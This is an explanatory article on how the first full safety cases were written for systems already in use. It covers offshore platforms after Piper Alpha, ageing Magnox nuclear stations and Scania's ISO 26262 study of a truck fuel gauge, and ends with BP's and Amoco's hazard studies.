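# What the first complete safety cases in offshore oil, nuclear power and road vehicles revealed

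## What a safety case is and why the first ones were written for systems already in use

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to operate in a particular setting. British law requires companies that run nuclear power stations and offshore oil and gas platforms to have one. Vehicle makers write them for car and truck electronics, Britain's armed forces require them for ships and aircraft, and a few AI developers have recently started writing them for their models. The operator, meaning the company responsible for the installation, has to make the argument. Offshore, a government regulator then formally decides whether the case is good enough for operation to continue, a decision called acceptance.

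Tim Kelly, a computer scientist at the University of York, spent much of his career on what safety cases should contain. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003), he wrote that the argument should show a system to be "acceptably safe to operate in a particular context". It need only show acceptable safety because nobody can reach absolute safety, and it must specify a context because almost anything is dangerous if misused. Kelly's example is a house brick, which nobody can argue is safe without first saying what it is for.

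Suppose a family buys a house with an old wooden garden swing, and the children use it all summer before a parent starts to worry. The safety case's claim is that the swing is safe enough for one child of up to 40 kilograms. The evidence is that the parent hung 120 kilograms of sandbags from the seat for an hour and nothing moved. The argument connects the evidence to the claim. A child who swings up to 60 degrees pulls on the beam with about twice her own weight at the bottom of the arc, and the sandbags weighed three times as much as a 40-kilogram child.

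That argument is decent, but it has a gap, which in a safety case means something the argument needs and lacks. Nobody has checked for rot inside the beam, where the bolts go through. Rot there would be a hazard, a condition that can lead to harm. An hour's test with sandbags in August is weak evidence that the beam will hold when it is wet in February. The parent can take out the bolts and look, replace the beam, or take the swing down. The children are already using the swing, so doing nothing would leave them exposed to the risk that the beam is rotten.

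Of the three parts, the argument is the one that gets left out. Kelly reviewed a number of real safety cases and found hundreds of pages of failure analysis with little explanation of how it related to safety, so readers had to guess. Kelly warned that a document with "Safety Case" on its cover may not be one.

### Why a certificate was not enough

A certificate shows that somebody followed the rules. The swing might have come with one, perfectly genuine, from the year of its manufacture.

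Rules can work very well. In *Safety Cases* (2002), Wilkinson, an official in Australia's offshore safety section, cites the British power press regulations of 1965. Nobody could use a press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. Those rules, enforced by inspectors, were widely credited with a dramatic fall in accidents. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) offers the stronger example of airliners, which have extremely low accident rates even though regulators certify them without asking for a safety case.

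Rules work less well where every installation is different. The standard example is the water spray on Piper Alpha, the North Sea platform that burned in 1988. Operators had to cover the whole production deck with spray. According to *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021), the pumps could lift only a limited amount of water that high, so full coverage required fine nozzles, which corrosion from the sea water kept blocking. Blocked nozzles found at one inspection were fixed, but others had blocked by the next. Only a few areas of the deck needed drenching, and an operator who had started by asking where a fire was likely could have put the water there.

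The rule was only partly to blame. The platform's owner, Occidental, was also neglectful, and a safety case cannot fix neglect. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, called the problem long-standing, and Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported his finding that Occidental had still not replaced the pipework by the time of the disaster.

Operators with safety cases must still follow rules, but in effect they write those rules themselves. Wilkinson explains that once the regulator has accepted a case, the operator commits an offence by running the installation in any way other than the case describes.

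### How safe is safe enough

The British standard is that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. It goes back to a 1949 court case over the death of a National Coal Board employee. As Sujan and colleagues describe it, an operator must keep reducing risk until the money or effort needed for the next reduction would be grossly out of proportion to its benefit. The test is deliberately weighted towards safety, so a parent who can replace a doubtful beam for £30 must do so, even if the old one would probably have been fine. Tony Barrell, who ran the new offshore regulator in the early 1990s, added in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that the burden of proof stays with the operator.

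Regulators divide risks into three bands: those so high that the system may not run whatever the cost, those so low that no further action is needed, and a wide middle band where risks must be made as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Some critics reject ALARP because it amounts to letting a company leave a death unprevented if preventing it is too expensive. The example they cite most often is Britain's decision not to fit automatic train protection across the rail network, after British Rail calculated that the costs far outweighed the benefits.

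Under ALARP, an existing installation may lawfully stay more dangerous than a new one, because the same improvement can cost far more to make. Moving a wall costs almost nothing while an oil platform is still a drawing, but may cost millions once the platform is operating. The change can therefore be compulsory for a new installation and grossly disproportionate for an old one.

Quantified risk assessment (QRA) means calculating how often accidents will happen and how many people they will harm. The nuclear industry calls its version probabilistic safety assessment.

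### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, oil or gas leaked on Piper Alpha and formed a flammable cloud, which ignited. The accident killed 167 people, 165 workers from the platform and two rescuers, and was the worst offshore accident the world had seen (Pape, 1992, *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases*). Government inspectors had visited in June 1987 and again in June 1988, the month before the fire. Cullen found that their reports bore little resemblance to what witnesses told his inquiry.

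His own report came out on 12 November 1990 with 106 recommendations, and the government immediately accepted all of them. The first, reproduced in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that regulations should require every operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations.

Cullen thought a company should write a safety case mainly for itself. *Safety Case*, an air-traffic reference article, quotes his inquiry as saying that the company should do the work "to assure itself that its operations are safe" and that "only secondarily is it a matter of demonstrating this to a regulatory body." This order of purposes is easy to agree with and hard to keep to. A company that writes for itself wants to know what is wrong, and may be glad to hear bad news early, while one that writes for the regulator wants a document that passes.

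Owners of hazardous chemical plants on land had already been sending safety reports to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace safety regulator, since 1984. But those rules did not apply offshore, and they only required owners to submit the reports. Mansfield notes in *Proposed Offshore Safety Cases* that HSE commented when a report looked inadequate but never formally accepted any. Some in the oil industry complained that requiring acceptance offshore went further than anything on land. Barrell replied that it made no sense to require companies to demonstrate safety and then decline to say whether they had succeeded.

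There were physical reasons to be stricter at sea. Mansfield describes a platform as a hotel, a heliport, a dock, a refinery, a power station and a drilling unit, all on an island often smaller than a football field. Workers sleep there, so each is exposed to the plant's hazards for about 4,000 hours a year, twice as long as a worker on land. In a fire, they may be unable to escape on foot. Cullen therefore wanted every installation to have a temporary refuge where people could shelter from fire, gas and smoke until they could get off. Because everything on a platform is close together, Barrell wanted operators to assess the whole installation and all its activities together, instead of one piece of hardware at a time.

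The government made *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* on 16 November 1992, and most of them came into force on 31 May 1993. Operators of existing installations had until 30 November 1993 to submit a case. They could keep operating while HSE assessed it, but after 30 November 1995 it was illegal to run an installation without an accepted case.

Operators already had some safety analyses to build on in 1993, because Cullen had asked them for several "forthwith", including how well the emergency systems would survive an accident and whether the crew could escape. So in offshore oil, a "first complete" case means the first to cover a whole installation, both its equipment and its management, and be submitted to a regulator who could reject it.

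### Nuclear power and road vehicles

The nuclear industry began producing safety cases about three decades earlier, also after a fire. In 1957 a reactor burned at Windscale, in north-west England. The Nuclear Installations Act 1959 followed, and Sujan and colleagues trace both the licensing of British reactors and the duty to produce a safety case to that Act. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 consolidated the earlier legislation, and some histories start from it instead. The duty itself is set out in the conditions attached to each site's licence, which require the operator to produce an adequate safety case, maintain it and review it periodically.

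Britain's first generation of power reactors, the gas-cooled Magnox stations, had safety documents from early on. Their builders expected them to last 20 to 25 years. As the stations neared that age, their owners wanted to keep running them, so each had to pass a Long Term Safety Review, which compared its 1950s or 1960s engineering with much later standards. For nuclear power, "first complete" refers to these reviews because they were the first time anyone re-argued the safety of an entire ageing station. In 2005 the UK government, in a report on its own nuclear safety record, credited periodic reviews with many years of improvements. A government is likely to judge its own record favourably, but the Magnox findings give this claim some support.

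At least one early nuclear safety case was written before the plant was built. The state electricity company proposed Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor of American design, and the public inquiry that opened in 1983 worked largely from its safety case.

Road vehicles were the last of the three industries to take up safety cases. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, first appeared in 2011 and was not prompted by any single disaster. Earlier guidelines from MISRA, a British-based motor industry group, had already discussed safety cases, but according to Sujan and colleagues the industry took a serious interest only after the standard appeared. The standard is not law, so a manufacturer does not need an inspector to accept its safety case and will not have its factory closed for lacking one. Under the standard, a project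 must produce a long list of documents and results, called work products, and a safety case that draws on them. Manufacturers already had plenty of test reports and design reviews before 2011, so "first complete" here means the first time a manufacturer tried to assemble the full set for one system and argue from it that the system was safe. The truck maker discussed next did this for a system that was already in its vehicles.

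### Arguing for something that already exists

Most of the first offshore safety cases were written for installations that already existed, whereas the textbook practice is to write the case alongside the design and revise the design if the case reveals a gap. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) records 216 cases for existing installations by the deadline of November 1993. By the end of March 1995 the Executive had received 13 for new designs, some of them too late for its comments to have much effect on the project. Wendes (1992), in *One Company's Experience of Formal Safety Assessment*, described BP's share of the work as the "retrospective and simultaneous assessment of 28 installations".

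The drafters of the regulations plainly expected safety case work to show that some working platforms needed changes. They required the case for a working platform to give details of any remedial work, meaning changes to equipment or procedures that the safety case work has shown to be necessary. The list of required contents for a platform at the design stage does not include remedial work.

Some of the remedial work was major. Wilkinson describes an operator who, with the regulations coming, built a second support structure in the sea for new living quarters and joined it to the old complex with a bridge. The bridge was 70 metres long, a length based on the predicted effects of a failure in one of the pipes rising from the seabed. On another platform, which dated from the 1970s, engineers preparing the case realised that long stretches of pressure relief pipework had no emergency shutdown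 valves. A later modification, to take a pipeline from a neighbouring field, had changed the layout. Fixing the problem cost about £6 million. Wilkinson names neither company, and these are examples chosen by an advocate, so they are weak evidence of how common such problems were. But they show that a platform could run for years with a serious fault that nobody had looked for. Wilkinson writes that preparing the case was sometimes the first time an operator had systematically analysed how its own installation worked.

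A safety case for an installation already in use can be biased, because the installation earns money and everyone involved knows which answer would be convenient. Charles Haddon-Cave, the English judge who investigated the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft in 2006, told a nuclear industry audience that safety cases for old equipment were often elaborate archaeology, in which consultants dug up decades-old design papers and described the machine as its designers had drawn it, ignoring its age (*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, 2017). He also passed on Kelly's name for a related failing, the "apologetic safety case", in which the writers admit that something does not quite work as intended and then explain why that is all right, because nobody wants to pay for a redesign.

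Kelly and a York colleague, John McDermid, thought it counterproductive to reconstruct the case that somebody should have written when the system was new. For old systems, they advised starting from the current hazards, asking which controls are inadequate, and putting the effort there. They also recommended arguing that "the risks are controlled", rather than that the system is safe, and marking where work remains.

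Offshore operators had a deadline for that work. An operator who found a missing valve in early 1994 had less than two years to satisfy HSE while the platform kept producing oil, or else had to shut it down.

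## Collecting the evidence: what a truck maker found missing

The Swedish truck maker Scania tried out ISO 26262 on its fuel gauge, which was already in its trucks and which its engineers had developed without following the standard. In *Industrial Experiences of Building a Safety Case in Compliance with ISO 26262* (2012), Dardar, Gallina and three colleagues described what they found when they looked for the evidence a safety case would need. Four of the five worked at Mälardalen University in Sweden, and the fifth, Mattias Nyberg, worked at Scania.

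Scania was not required to do this, because the standard then covered passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes and Scania's trucks weigh more than 16 tonnes. Dardar and colleagues expected a new edition to include heavy trucks by 2016. Gallina and Nyberg's *Reconciling the ISO 26262-compliant and the agile documentation management*, a follow-up on Scania's paperwork, revised that estimate to 2018.

### A fuel gauge that can cause a crash

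The system has one sensor (a float in the fuel tank) and three electronic control units, the small computers that run different parts of a truck. The coordinator unit estimates how much fuel is left. The engine management unit calculates how fast the engine is burning it. The instrument cluster shows the estimated fuel level on the dashboard gauge, and a lamp warns the driver when the level falls below a set point.

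The float alone would give a jumpy reading because fuel moves around the tank on steep hills, sharp bends and rough ground. Jaradat, Graydon and Bate use what is evidently the same system as their example in *The Role of Architectural Model Checking in Conducting Preliminary Safety Assessment*. They explain that the software smooths the reading with a Kalman filter, which estimates a true value from noisy measurements.

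An overstated fuel reading is dangerous because the truck can run dry in heavy traffic. The engine then stops, the driver loses power steering, and according to Jaradat and colleagues the brakes could fail as well. If the gauge shows too little fuel, the driver only refuels earlier than necessary.

### From a hazard to a line of code

Under ISO 26262, engineers combine each hazard with a driving situation, because a truck that runs out of fuel in its depot harms nobody. They rate the combination on three scales: how badly it could hurt people (severity), how often the situation comes up (exposure), and how well the driver or others could still avoid the harm (controllability). A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. Combinations that fall below A need only ordinary quality management.

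Jaradat and colleagues give the fuel system's level as C, which is high for a gauge. The level determines how much checking the engineers must do. For software architecture at level A, the standard most strongly recommends that colleagues walk through the design together. At level C, it strongly recommends a formal inspection and an analysis of how control and data flow through the program. It also recommends, less strongly, formal verification, a mathematical check that a design has a given property.

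The next step is the safety goal, the top-level requirement that keeps the hazard from doing harm. Westman and Nyberg's *A Reference Example on the Specification of Safety Requirements using ISO 26262* gives one for the fuel system and traces it down to the code on Scania's trucks. The goal requires the gauge to show less fuel than the tank holds, or to drop below zero, while the parking brake is off. Drivers would hate a gauge permanently stuck below zero, but it would meet this goal because it would never mislead them into running out of fuel.

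From the goal, engineers derive a functional safety requirement, which states what a part of the system must do without saying how. Here the coordinator must send the dashboard a fuel level lower than the true one, or send an error code. A technical safety requirement then begins to say how. The value that reaches the estimating software must match the float's position, or a status flag must read "error". At the bottom is a requirement on a single piece of software: if the voltage from the sensor is outside its normal range, set the flag to "error". (Westman and Nyberg altered some names and figures to protect Scania's design.)

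Each requirement inherits the ASIL of the one above it. A few lines of code that read a voltage can therefore be rated ASIL C because the hazard several steps up the chain is a truck stalled in traffic. An engineer who edits those lines five years later will not know this unless someone has recorded the links.

The chain also depends on conditions outside the coordinator. The float has to stay within 10 percent of the true fuel level, which it won't if a mechanic has fitted the sensor badly. Nobody may refuel while the parking brake is off. Westman and Nyberg recorded these conditions as assumptions and noted who or what had to make each one true, such as the driver for the refuelling rule.

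### What Scania had and what it lacked

Dardar and colleagues studied the fuel system, the standard and Scania's usual way of developing products, and interviewed the employees who had worked on the system. They then compared the evidence the standard required with the evidence the company had.

| What the evidence covers | What Scania already had | What the team made afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| What the system is | A description of the system and its connections, requirements at several levels, block diagrams | A design description in SysML, a standard modelling language |
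| What can go wrong | A failure analysis of each function | A second hazard study and a fault tree |
| How serious it is | Nothing listed | ASIL ratings |
| What safety demands | Nothing in the standard's form | Safety goals, functional and technical safety requirements |
| Whether the system works | Simulations, model checking, tests of the control units separately and together | Nothing listed |
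| How it all connects | Tables from requirements to test results | Tables from hazards to goals, requirements and design |
| How the system handles faults | Nothing listed | Safety mechanisms, such as detecting a faulty input signal |

Scania's testing was good. Its engineers had simulated the gauge on uphill and downhill roads, bolted the control units to test plates and run them together. They had also checked some of the requirements for the fuel estimate and the low-fuel warning by model checking, in which a program explores every state a design can reach. A table in the test report listed the requirement tested and the result for each test case.

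So the company could show that the gauge met its requirements, but it had much less written evidence that those were the right requirements for keeping people safe. Nobody had rated the hazards or turned them into safety goals, and no document linked a hazard to the part of the design that dealt with it. In the family swing example from the previous section, this would be like having the sandbag test without the reasoning about how hard a child pulls on the beam.

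The added hazard study used a version of HAZOP, in which a team goes through a system asking what would happen if each flow or signal were missing, late, too high and so on. It found no new hazards and changed none of the old ones. This gives some support to Scania's earlier analysis, although a fuel gauge is simple and people who already have one list of hazards tend to write a similar one. The gaps found in this system were therefore mainly in records and reasoning, whereas the oil platform had been missing shutdown valves.

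The last row of the table is a possible exception. Dardar and colleagues say they provided safety mechanisms "in the system design", which could mean new protection or a proper description of protection the trucks already had. The latter is more likely, because the production code that Westman and Nyberg describe checks for faulty signals. But Westman and Nyberg's paper came later, so this evidence is not conclusive.

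The fault tree was more useful to Scania than the second hazard study. In its existing failure analysis, Scania took each function and considered what would happen if its output came early, late or not at all. A fault tree works backward from an unwanted event to the combinations of faults that could cause it. The company found this second view helpful and wanted to use the method again.

Dardar and colleagues left a large gap by not defining "acceptably safe" for the fuel system. They proceeded as if a definition existed or could come later, though ALARP requires weighing costs against benefits to reach one. That was reasonable in a research project about collecting evidence, but an offshore operator could not have submitted such a case to its regulator.

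### Nearly a hundred documents for a fuel gauge

Dardar and colleagues counted almost 100 work products that a project must produce to comply fully with the standard. The list hardly depends on the system, so a fuel gauge and a set of brakes start with much the same one, though engineers may tailor it to the project. Gallina and Nyberg later wanted Scania to agree with its safety assessors on the smallest set of work products that the rules allowed.

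A work product can be a single table or a small book. In their master's thesis, *Development of a Collision Avoidance Truck System from a Functional Safety Perspective*, Gradin and Ortman (2011) applied three parts of the draft standard to a Scania system that would steer a truck to avoid an imminent collision. The thesis is 162 pages long, with about 18 pages on the technical safety requirements. The comparison with a gauge is rough, because the system was new and far more complicated. But they stopped at hardware, and full compliance would also have required work on software, production and operation.

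The Scania fuel study gives no hours or costs, and it is not a complete safety case. The paper contains arguments for only one activity, the hazard analysis and risk assessment, drawn in a diagram notation that a later section explains. It refers readers to Dardar's master's thesis, then due in 2013, for the rest. Readers of the paper alone can check what evidence the team collected, but not whether the whole argument was sound.

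Dardar and colleagues found that some evidence existed but was hard to find, either because nobody had documented it or because staff did not know that it counted as evidence. The second problem is easy to fix by asking the right person, and the team recommended training employees in what the standard requires. Missing documentation can be expensive to fix. If an engineer remembers running a test but has no record of it, the company has to repeat the test or leave part of its argument unsupported. The team could interview the people who built the system, whereas many of the people who built a 1970s oil platform would have retired before anyone asked them for evidence.

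They also warned that companies could easily end up with "unfounded" safety cases, whose claims have no evidence behind them, because it is often unclear what evidence a requirement calls for.

### Other vehicle makers had the same trouble

Four years before the Scania study, Törner and Öhman (2008), in *Automotive Safety Case*, asked three vehicle manufacturers about introducing safety cases. The researchers recorded 18 reasons for having them and 21 ways to use them, including in design work and communication. According to Törner's doctoral thesis, *On Hazard Identification and Safety Cases In the Automotive Domain* (2008), the findings came from interviews with ten people, who also raised ten issues and gave 85 requirements for safety cases. Most of the requirements were about efficiency.

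The people interviewed expected more work, and they did not think a safety case would replace any of the documents they already produced. They also doubted that they could get the information, or that their companies had people who knew how to build a safety case. These were forecasts from only ten people, but Scania's experience fits them well. Everything the team produced was in addition to the company's existing documents, some evidence was hidden, and university researchers did much of the work.

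Born, Favaro and Kath (2010) had more practical experience, including a project at a German car maker. According to Dardar and colleagues' summary of their main findings, companies liked their existing safety processes and were slow to change them, so they adopted the standard's documentation first and left the process for later. They then focused on managing documents at the expense of the content.

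*Application of ISO 26262 in Practice*, a 2009 presentation by two firms that took part in this kind of work, ikv++ technologies and Intecs, shows how that happened. One customer had supplied 21 different document templates. Engineers copied information from one document into others, then gave each hazard, requirement and test an identification number and typed the cross-references by hand.

Documents kept this way become inconsistent. If an engineer changes the fuel level at which the low-fuel lamp comes on, the old figure remains in the failure analysis, the test report and the safety argument, where somebody pasted it. The engineer has no reliable way to find every copy, so a year later the safety argument may still give the old figure, which no truck uses.

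The two firms proposed storing each fact once, in a linked computer model, and generating the documents from it. They sold tools and consulting for this approach. They had tried it with a German car maker but listed its advantages without measurements. Dardar and colleagues, who had nothing to sell, also recommended a model-based approach for Scania.

The firms attributed the hurry to German product liability law, under which a manufacturer could escape liability for a defect only if nobody could have detected it with the state of the art at the time of sale. Some lawyers told car makers that even the draft of ISO 26262 counted as the state of the art. A company given that advice has a good reason to want a complete file in case of a lawsuit, and this aim replaces Lord Cullen's idea that a company should write the case mainly to assure itself.

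### Whether the links have become easier to keep

Traceability means being able to follow the links from a hazard through goals and requirements to the design and tests, and back again. Scania's test reports contained some of these links, but the company had no systematic way of maintaining all of them. When Gallina and Nyberg wrote about the subject again, Scania still kept its documents mainly in Word and Excel.

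They thought part of the difficulty was cultural. Scania left decisions to its teams, kept job roles loose and treated unnecessary paperwork as waste, while ISO 26262 requires a named safety manager and a lot of paperwork. They proposed replacing the safety manager with a "safety case generator", a chain of linked tools that would assemble the safety case from whatever documents the teams produced. Only part of the chain existed when they wrote, including a tool for writing requirements at every level. The earlier study had found that some evidence was never written down, and a generator could not link to that evidence, although it could keep the other links in order.

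Later industry studies give little sign that traceability has become easy. In *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems* (2019), three senior experts, two of them from the automotive industry, described trouble with baselines, the fixed snapshots of which document versions belong together. They also found it hard to pass safety information to suppliers and to get it back in a form they could understand, both of which a truck maker must do if it buys its sensors.

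*When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022) describes a large telecommunications company where researchers had planned a project around the links between requirements and tests, then discovered that there were none. Scania did have such links. In *Why don't we trace?*, Ruiz, Hu and Dalpiaz (2023) studied what stops companies from maintaining links. According to *ReqToCode* (2026), the 55 practitioners in that study said that tracing was still costly and manual, and that frequent rounds of development kept breaking the links. Commercial tools for storing links are common, but the links are kept separate from the code, so a programmer can delete the function that meets a safety requirement and get no warning.

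None of these surveys covers vehicle makers alone, so car and truck companies may have done better than the rest. More links may not always be an improvement, either. *SoK* (2026), a review of traceability research, concludes that links made without a clear use cost money to maintain and bring almost no benefit, and it recommends pruning them regularly. That is sensible for ordinary software, but a company working to ISO 26262 has less freedom to prune because it must be able to show how its hazards, requirements and tests relate.

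Researchers have been trying to recover missing links with AI. *TraceLLM* (2026) finds roughly 60 to 70 percent of the true links. That helps an engineer who will check the results, but it isn't enough for a safety argument on its own. In *Multimodal Requirements Traceability Link Recovery in Industrial Settings*, Huang, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tried a harder and more realistic task, using requirements from a Japanese industrial system in which many of the links involved pictures. Their method scored 0.31, compared with 0.11 for an earlier text-only method, on a scale where 1 means finding every true link and no false ones.

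AI may also help with the hazard analysis itself. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, built a test from 3,000 cases that safety engineers had analysed in real vehicle projects, all involving a vehicle that produces driving force when it should not. They tried nine AI models, since overtaken by stronger ones. The models wrote plausible descriptions of hazards but were poor at choosing the ASIL. The best scored 0.26 out of 1 on a measure that counts rare levels as heavily as common ones, whereas two engineers reviewing the same cases agreed on about 90 percent of their judgements. When the models were asked to write out their reasoning first, they made one serious error more often, rating 41 percent of the cases that deserved an ASIL as below level A, up from 15 percent. Scania's team had plenty of hazards but no ASIL ratings, so these models would have helped it least with the ratings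 it lacked.

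## Analysing the hazards of oil platforms already in production

BP had to meet a deadline for all 28 of its installations in British waters, whereas Scania's team studied one fuel gauge and had no regulator waiting for the result. Twenty-four produced oil or gas, one pumped water back into a reservoir, one was a floating emergency support vessel, and two were still under construction. The biggest platforms had 200 people on board, while the smallest gas platforms usually had nobody.

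Wendes, who worked on BP's safety cases in Aberdeen, described the job in a 1992 paper, while it was still under way. Wendes called the paper one person's view after eighteen months "at the coal face", and it is franker about the problems than company papers tend to be.

The two unfinished platforms were easy to analyse, because BP had done the safety studies as part of the design and only had to pull them together. For the others, engineers had to start from the platform as it stood. Few people knew how to do this, and every operator wanted them at the same time. *The Application of Risk Assessment to Existing Installations* (Cox, 1990) pointed out that engineers had mostly used offshore risk assessment for new projects, while well over 100 major British platforms might now need it retrospectively.

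### The four studies Cullen wanted at once

BP began with the four studies that Cullen had asked for "forthwith" and worked out its own method for each from the relevant paragraphs of his report.

| Study | What the engineers started from | What they did | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire risk | A grid of plant areas against the sections of pipework that valves can shut off | Modelled the worst credible fires and explosions in each area | Levels of damage and critical weaknesses |
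| Evacuation, escape and rescue | A description of the existing boats, routes and other means of leaving | Checked them against current and proposed standards, then assessed them with and without an accident | A judgement on whether people could get off |
| Emergency systems | An agreed list of systems, plus accidents from the fire study | Found how each system could fail, then applied the accidents to the vulnerable parts | The overall effect on each system |
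| Smoke and gas ingress | A survey of ventilation, doors and holes through the walls | Judged whether the protection was adequate | A list of weak points |

The grid in the fire study matters because a fire burns until its fuel runs out. If valves close at both ends of a length of pipe, only the fuel between them can feed the fire.

Piper Alpha's fire pumps illustrate the purpose of the emergency systems study. Occidental kept the diesel pumps on manual whenever divers were in the water, and Oil & Gas Journal reported Cullen's finding that the company had ignored a recommendation to change this. The crew normally started the pumps from the control room. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Piper Alpha after 35 years*, the wall protecting that room could resist fire but not an explosion, and the first blast wrecked the room. An engineer checking the pumps alone might have passed them, but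 one who asked what would still work after an explosion next door had a much better chance of seeing that the control room and the pumps would be lost together.

The fire study should have come first and the evacuation study last, because whether a staircase is a usable escape route depends on where fires are likely to be. But Cullen had set a twelve-month limit for the evacuation study, and *The Assessment of Evacuation, Escape and Rescue Provisions on Offshore Installations* (Wallace, 1992) quotes the recommendation as allowing even that long only to companies with many installations. By the time BP had set up a team and written a method, it had about eight months left for 25 installations, or roughly one every ten days, so it could not wait for the fire results.

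So BP did the studies out of order. It split the emergency systems study in two and left the second half until it had the fire results. It ran the smoke study separately because the fire study hardly modelled how smoke or gas would move. In all four studies, BP aimed to find critical weaknesses quickly. It relied mainly on engineering judgement, with some calculation of how far heat and blast would reach.

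### Drawing fires on a deck plan

*Analytical Methods and Working Experience with Post-Cullen Analysis* (Forster and Wong, 1992) explains how Amoco's evacuation team decided which fires to test its escape routes against when it had no fire study. Amoco had 18 installations to cover in less than twelve months. It started from "almost a clean sheet of paper" because no report of this kind had existed in Britain before.

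Amoco and its consultants defined a set of standard fires. One was a jet of burning methane from a hole 25 millimetres wide, at about twenty times atmospheric pressure. Others were pools of burning liquid 2, 5 or 10 metres across. For each installation, the team chose ten to fifteen places where such a fire could start and drew the heat zones to scale on the deck plan. They took 4 kilowatts per square metre, which blisters skin in 30 seconds, as the limit for walking through a heat zone. At 20 kilowatts per square metre, skin blisters in 5 seconds, and a person exposed for 40 seconds has an even chance of dying.

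They then graded every route to the muster point (the place where the crew gathers) as good, moderate or poor. Their sample was a fictional platform they described as typical. Its muster point was the control room, and most of the routes to it were poor. On a real platform, Amoco stopped using a control room as the main muster point and sent people to a safer refuge, usually in the living quarters. It also added doors on the sheltered sides of accommodation blocks and put more smoke hoods, which each last up to 20 minutes, around its installations.

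Counting the equipment would not have revealed most of this. The sample installation had 69 lifeboat seats for 24 people, far above the recommended minimum of 150 percent. Piper Alpha had lifeboats too, but *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries* records that smoke stopped people from reaching them. Wallace reports a study for the operators' trade association that compared improvements on a hypothetical platform. Protecting the places where people board the lifeboats cut the risk by 35 percent, and better procedures and training cut it by 34 percent. Moving the boats cut it by 3.5 percent and cost about ten times as much per death avoided as protecting the boarding areas. The results depended heavily on the platform's design, so they could not replace a study of each platform.

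Amoco's method assumed that a fire would not spread, which was a serious weakness. Piper Alpha was so deadly because the fire spread. About 20 minutes after the pool fire reached the deck below, it burned through a gas pipe from the neighbouring Tartan platform, and the escaping gas became an enormous jet of flame. Amoco also left the analysis of explosions to the full safety case.

Some of the study's other assumptions were too pessimistic. It assumed that every leak would catch fire at once and without warning, and that no equipment would shield anybody from the heat. Later calculations showed that such fires were fairly rare, and Amoco decided that pool fires on the sample platform's main deck would not lead to a major accident. Quick studies of this kind are useful for finding faults such as a missing door, but they are a poor guide to how much those faults matter.

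### Thirty people in Aberdeen

BP let each platform, or small group of linked platforms, run largely as its own business. A central team that wrote a safety case and handed it over would have conflicted with that arrangement and with Cullen's view that the people who run an installation should own its case. But BP needed speed and consistency, so it still set up a central "Cullen Team".

The central team wrote the methods for all four studies. Each group of platforms appointed a coordinator, who hired engineers for the emergency systems and smoke studies. The central team kept control of the fire and evacuation studies, where the shortage of experts was worst. In 1991 the team peaked at around 30 full-time people, with about 10 more working full time at the installations. That is fewer than two people per installation. The work cost several million pounds in 1990 and 1991, and Wendes expected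 later years to cost more.

BP also rushed one existing platform, Forties Charlie, through the process as a pilot. Wendes calls the pilot useful but doesn't say what it taught. Shell's pilot was Cormorant A. In Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* (1994), the platform's manager explained that Shell had picked it because it was possibly the most complex in the British North Sea, and he thought its safety case would serve as a model for all the others. This makes sense for other big platforms, but it is less obvious that a small, unmanned gas platform needs a cut-down version of the same document.

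By 1992 the central team had shrunk to 4, while more than 20 people worked full time at the installations, helped by part-timers and many consultants. Staff at the installations had begun writing their safety cases, and the draft regulations required far more risk calculation than BP had expected. Moving the work to the installations was useful because many more people in the company now thought about major accidents, but keeping their methods consistent took a lot of effort.

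Because of the deadline for finishing remedial work, BP needed a programme of changes ready when it submitted each case in November 1993. It therefore had to commit money before then, possibly while the analysis was still going on.

### What nobody could calculate

The first four studies identified concerns that needed closer analysis. BP devoted much of this second round to fires and explosions on the upper decks, calculating in detail how heat and blast would affect the structure, decks and walls. The second round was about ten times as complex and expensive as the first.

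According to Wendes, BP did not yet trust the available technology to handle four subjects rigorously: smoke and gas getting into the temporary refuge, other threats to life there (such as rising heat), loss of command, and human factors (how people behave).

All four concern the refuge or the people in it. Pape compares the refuge to the protected control room of an onshore chemical plant, but a refuge has to hold everyone on the installation. Mansfield adds that the people in charge need instruments there to follow the fire and confirm that the water spray and shutdown systems are working, as well as a way to talk to the outside world.

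These needs can conflict. Shutting the ventilation helps keep smoke out, but it also traps heat. A resting adult gives off about 100 watts, so 100 people in a sealed refuge heat it as much as ten one-kilowatt electric fires would, even before any heat comes through the walls. A commander who can't think clearly because of the heat or smoke may make bad decisions or send people out too early.

Earlier research was little help with smoke and gas. Mansfield explains that scientists had mostly studied how far the effects of accidents at land plants would reach, because the public lived beyond the site boundary. They had concentrated on gases heavier than air, which can drift a long way along the ground. The main gas on a platform is methane, stored at high pressure, and walls and equipment block and channel it as it spreads. Offshore engineers needed to know what would happen within a few metres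 of the leak, which was especially hard to predict for explosions.

Piper Alpha shows how much these gaps mattered. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Loss Prevention Bulletin, smoke killed 109 people, 13 drowned, and 11 died of injuries, including burns. Investigators could not establish the cause of 4 other deaths, and 30 bodies were never found. Smoke, the first item on BP's list, therefore killed about four in five of the people whose bodies were recovered.

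The platform also suffered a loss of command. The risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, quoted in Flight Safety Australia, described it as "decapitated" by the first explosion, which also killed or disabled senior staff. Men gathered in the accommodation block, but according to Oil & Gas Journal's account of the inquiry, nobody made a concerted attempt to evacuate them. Of the 61 survivors, 28 escaped the block by climbing down ropes and hoses or jumping into the sea.

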